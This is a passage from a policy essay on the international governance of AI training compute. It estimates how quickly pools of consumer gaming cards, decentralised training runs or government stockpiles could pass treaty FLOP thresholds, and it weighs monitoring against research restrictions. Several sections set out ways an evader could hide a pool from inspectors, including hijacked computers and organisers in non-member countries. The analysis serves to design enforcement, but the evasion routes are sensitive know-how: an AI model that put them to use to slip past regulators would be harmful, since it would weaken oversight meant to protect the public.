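and they reach 10^24 FLOP in about 1.2 million seconds, or 14 days. The cards would cost $20 million at launch prices, but nobody would have to buy them. If shops sell 940,000 fast cards a year, the figure assumed earlier for registration, the pool needs about one percent of a year's buyers.

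| Assumptions | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 cards, all day, FP8, fivefold loss | 14 days |
| The same, in FP16 | 28 days |
| The same, with a tenfold loss | 28 days |
| The same, with cards working eight hours a day | 41 days |
| The same, with 1,000 cards | 138 days |
| All four changes together | 4.5 years |

The number of cards matters most and is the hardest to estimate. The networking loss is easier to check because people have now trained several models on distributed hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies linking several of their own data centers and communities pooling machines over the internet, two practices that go by the same name. A regime that monitors data centers already covers the first, so only community pools matter for leakage.

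The closest real example of the imagined pool ran between May and June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, with 330 outside machines joining and leaving. The system split the model into seven stages, so no machine held all of it. Each worker handled one stage and passed on its results in a form about a hundred times smaller than usual. Machines working on the same stage occasionally averaged 5 percent of their weights in the background, instead of waiting for each other after every step.

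The run performed 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, three times the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval and monitoring. It was 63 percent as efficient as a normal H100 cluster. The pooled hardware processed a steady 170,000 tokens a second at 4.2 tokens per TFLOP, which works out to about 40,000 TFLOP/s, or 41 H100-equivalents. If 4,000 H100-equivalents performed as well per unit as these 41 did over the whole run, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, which almost exactly matches the calculated figure.

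A pool a hundred times larger would not work as well. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a number on the loss, using experiments in which every participant trains a full copy of the model and the copies then merge. Going from one participant to eight cost as much quality as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same, 10,000 participants lose

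1.5^(log₈ 10,000) = 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

so a pool needs six times the FLOP for the same result. This is an extrapolation from eight to ten thousand, and it is a little worse than the fivefold loss assumed above.

The Pluralis volunteers may also not have been mostly people at home. The median outside machine had 504 GB of main memory, compared with 32 GB in a typical gaming computer, and a download speed of 703 Mbit/s. Many were presumably servers or rented machines with gaming cards. Pluralis ran the first and last stages and part of every stage between. Machines from 612 internet addresses tried to join, 208 got in, and the company admitted about 60 at a time. The hypothetical pool of 10,000 is about sixteen times the number of addresses that tried to join.

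### The largest runs so far

Larger decentralised runs have used data-center chips. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with open participation and payment through a blockchain. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token, that comes to

6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

or about half of the draft's ban. On standard tests the model roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as much text. But each participant had to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and eight B200s exceed 16 H100-equivalents by themselves. Under the draft, every one of those sites would already need declaring. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, written by a competitor, puts the cost at about $50 an hour per participant and concludes that almost no one can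 join.

Like Pluralis, Macrocosmos split its model so that each participant needed only one chip. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in five American data centers trained a model with 100 billion weights at about 65 percent of normal speed. The trade site calls this the largest decentralized run ever announced. That is true of the model's size, but the A100s would need a year at peak speed to do as much computing as training Covenant-72B took.

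Orion-100B's 48 chips add up to 15.1 H100-equivalents, which is under the draft's original limit of 16. Only MIRI's later limit on memory would cover them.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs used 1,000 times less compute than those for the largest models. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because no project is likely to gather enough machines. The biggest volunteer computing network ever, folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research and peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

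This is reassuring for someone who cares about the frontier, but not for a tool-only regime with a low cap, since 2 × 10^25 FLOP is twenty times the draft's ban threshold. The largest active training network that Epoch AI found was already running at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, slightly faster than the hypothetical 10,000 gaming cards. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects limit what regulators can achieve by monitoring large data centers.

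### Whether a pool can hide

MIRI thinks an evader probably could not keep a large distributed training run secret. Governments would first locate most existing AI chips, leaving few to hide. The treaty would reward and protect any technician who reported one of the evader's tens of thousands of sites. The United States and China could also demand inspections, at random or on suspicion, and evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the rest.

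All of this works well against one organisation that owns thousands of hidden sites, but much less well against volunteers, who need no technicians because they maintain their own computers. The initial count would miss their cards if gaming cards were exempt, and inspectors would need to enter homes.

Volunteers, by contrast, have to hear about a project before they can join. Pluralis published a live dashboard showing how many machines were taking part and where they were. A central service checked each machine that wanted to join and issued it a short-lived credential, so that the company could remove cheats. Officials could have joined like anyone else and then ordered the company to stop issuing credentials. A pool that recruited privately would be harder to find, but it would struggle to attract enough volunteers.

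There are ways around this. A thousand trusted people might keep their run secret for the 138 days it would take. Criminals could take over strangers' computers, as they have done to mine cryptocurrency, though some owners would notice the heat, the noise and the electricity bill. The organisers could also work from a country outside the agreement and recruit there. The agreement's members could then still warn or punish participants, but they couldn't shut the project down themselves.

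### A stockpile bought by a government

A government can fill a pool without volunteers by buying the cards. IAPS simulated this for China up to 2035 in three scenarios. In the baseline, Chinese buyers legally import gaming cards, but few enough to avoid provoking tighter American controls. In the second, they invest massively and keep broad market access, which IAPS considers implausible and uses as an upper bound. In the third, the United States enforces its rules better, so the buyers have less access and must turn partly to smuggling.

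A well-funded effort could build a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement might reduce that number about threefold. Even so, such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4, and within five years it could train a model with the compute that IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5.

IAPS found this less alarming than it sounds because the stockpile would provide at most a fifth of the computing power likely to come from China's own AI chips. That comparison is not reassuring under a tool-only regime, because inspectors would be tracking the Chinese AI chips and the gaming cards would make up all the secret capacity. With the same losses as the volunteer pool, 100,000 RTX 5090s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 33 hours.

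A regime can tolerate gaming cards in homes without tolerating bulk purchases of them for training AI models. Those purchases would show up in trade figures and wholesale orders long before the buyer had trained a model, and checking those records does not involve any household.

### Does it matter who is ahead?

Defenders of accepting leakage usually compare small users with those who have the most computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, recommends that governments leave small-scale computing out of their controls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, gives the reasoning behind such an exemption. Better methods let more people reach any given capability, but they also let those with the most computing power go further. The leaders therefore encounter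 each new danger first and have some time to prepare before it spreads. Aarne and Petrie's case for exempting gaming cards rests on the same idea.

Scher and colleagues reject the comparison. They think the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Some technologies, such as biological weapons, may favour the attacker however good the defender's AI is. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers will probably have the new tool for a while before defenders have fixed everything. And if nobody can control a superintelligence, having more chips than whoever built it makes little difference.

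The disagreement comes from considering different kinds of harm. A defender with better models and more computing has an advantage against fraud or hacking, so a fixed amount of leakage becomes less worrying as the defender improves. The same leakage remains just as dangerous if the threat is a single uncontrollable system.

A tool-only regime's cap also limits the defenders, and how much depends on where governments set it. The pool of 10,000 cards could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year after losses, 26 times the MIRI draft's ban. The same pool would need 38 years to pass Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. A high cap makes leakage nearly harmless by comparison, but it lets legal developers build many of the models that the low cap is meant to prevent.

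Defenders would keep one advantage under any cap, which is more computing power. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, about 3,700 times the pool. Monitored data centers could run approved models on an enormous scale, for instance to find and fix software flaws before anyone exploits them. The draft also lets its technical agency authorize exceptions, including otherwise banned runs for purposes such as safety evaluations. A government that relies on defenders would need to use that clause and accept that it weakens the ban.

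### Restricting research instead of watching homes

Every figure so far assumes today's methods. Scher and colleagues expect better methods to make consumer computers dangerous eventually. They call monitoring those computers "certainly not morally desirable", so they would restrict research into such methods instead.

To work out how much the restriction has to achieve, suppose that training a dangerous model would take 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP today, and that this requirement falls by a factor of g every year. The table shows how many years it would take before a pool of 10,000 RTX 5090s, or a single card, could train the model within one year, assuming hardware doesn't get faster.

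| g | 10^26 FLOP, pool | 10^26 FLOP, one card | 10^27 FLOP, pool | 10^27 FLOP, one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 years | 8 years | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 3.3 years | 22 years | 9 years | 28 years |
| 1.2 | 7 years | 49 years | 20 years | 62 years |

Slowing progress from 3× to 1.5× a year gives regulators a decade or more before a single consumer card becomes a concern, but only a few years before a pool of cards does. A regime meant to prevent pooling therefore has to nearly stop progress or detect the pools.

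Some supporters of a halt think the minimum hardware needed is even lower. One of them argues that training a superintelligence on a laptop is probably possible in principle, because the human brain shows how inefficient today's methods are. On that view, light controls on data centers are worth having but would only delay superintelligence. Eventually, governments would need controls far more intrusive than nuclear inspections, unless someone worked out how to make superintelligence safe.

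A sceptic answers that the brain is efficient partly because evolution did much of the optimization in advance and stored the result in the genome. A laptop that starts from random weights lacks that advantage. But the sceptic also finds it plausible that someone could gather ready-made pieces and finish the job on a laptop in weeks or months. Public weights are such pieces, which is another reason to worry about them.

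Another supporter of a halt accepts the principle but thinks it won't matter for a century or so, because people can simply decline to do the research. He argues that most progress needs industrial investment, and thinks it roughly 85 percent likely that ending the investment would be enough. Critics reply that useful experiments fit on small machines, that millions of people find AI interesting, and that people using rooms of computers too small to count as data centers might succeed in 10 to 15 years. Physics offers some support for the critics. Laser methods might one day make uranium enrichment cheap, yet scientists are free to do and publish most of the basic work, and the authorities step in only near the end.

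A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project suggests that the timing of limits on computing growth matters as much as the principle. In the model, stopping all growth in computing for training and experiments at the start of 2027 delayed fully automated coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 caused a delay of only about a year.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods, distributed training, chip manufacturing and more efficient chips. An international office would sort research projects into monitored and forbidden ones, and member states could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in such a run would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place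 auditors in some organisations.

The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Monitoring these people intrudes less overall than monitoring hundreds of millions of home computers, but much more on each person. It also misses amateurs, since the drafters estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

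American courts might not allow a ban on publishing better training algorithms. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the doctrine. A ban on publishing algorithms would cover far more people and far more ordinary work. The drafters call research restrictions controversial and say they are not excited about them, but they may be right that nothing else keeps homes out of the regime for long.

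### What has to be stricter in return

A regime that does not monitor home inference has to rely more on its other controls. The most important is control over the release of model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published. The regime should test every capable model before its developer publishes it, including how the model behaves after fine-tuning with 10^23 FLOP, since a determined private owner has access to that much compute.

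Enforcement should target the people who run a pool before those who lend it a card. The operators are few, and they write the software, admit the machines, and know what the pool is training. Rewards for informers also suit pools, because a sizable pool has many members who could claim one. To find stockpiles, governments need wholesale and import figures for fast gaming cards in each country.

Regulators also have to measure how dangerous the leakage is. A government laboratory could try to build the most dangerous model it can using public methods, public weights and only as much computing power as a home or a pool of consumer machines might have. The results would be the best evidence on whether tolerating the leakage is still safe. The MIRI draft already provides for testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly to detect progress made despite the bans.

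| Sign | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The laboratory gets a specified dangerous ability out of home-sized computing | A single home has become enough |
| A model with public weights has such an ability | Limits on training have come too late for that ability |
| A pool completes a run above 10^24 FLOP | Organisers can recruit and coordinate enough machines |
| The compute needed for a fixed test score halves within a year | The research restrictions are failing |
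| A country's imports of fast cards far exceed what its gamers buy | Somebody may be building a stockpile |

Under the draft, the head of the technical agency can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Tightening the rules this way would still leave the cards in people's homes.

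The signs therefore have to prompt action early. If new measures take T years to reach most home computers, and the compute requirement falls by a factor of g each year, action should start while a dangerous training run still takes g^T times the compute available in a home. With a five-year delay, that is about 8 times if g is 1.5 and 243 times if g is 3. The largest cluster that an owner may keep undeclared can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, and 243 times that is 1.2 × 10^26, close to Nesov's guess for the compute needed to match Claude Fable 5.0. If such a model is too dangerous for private hands and g stays at 3, it is already time to act.
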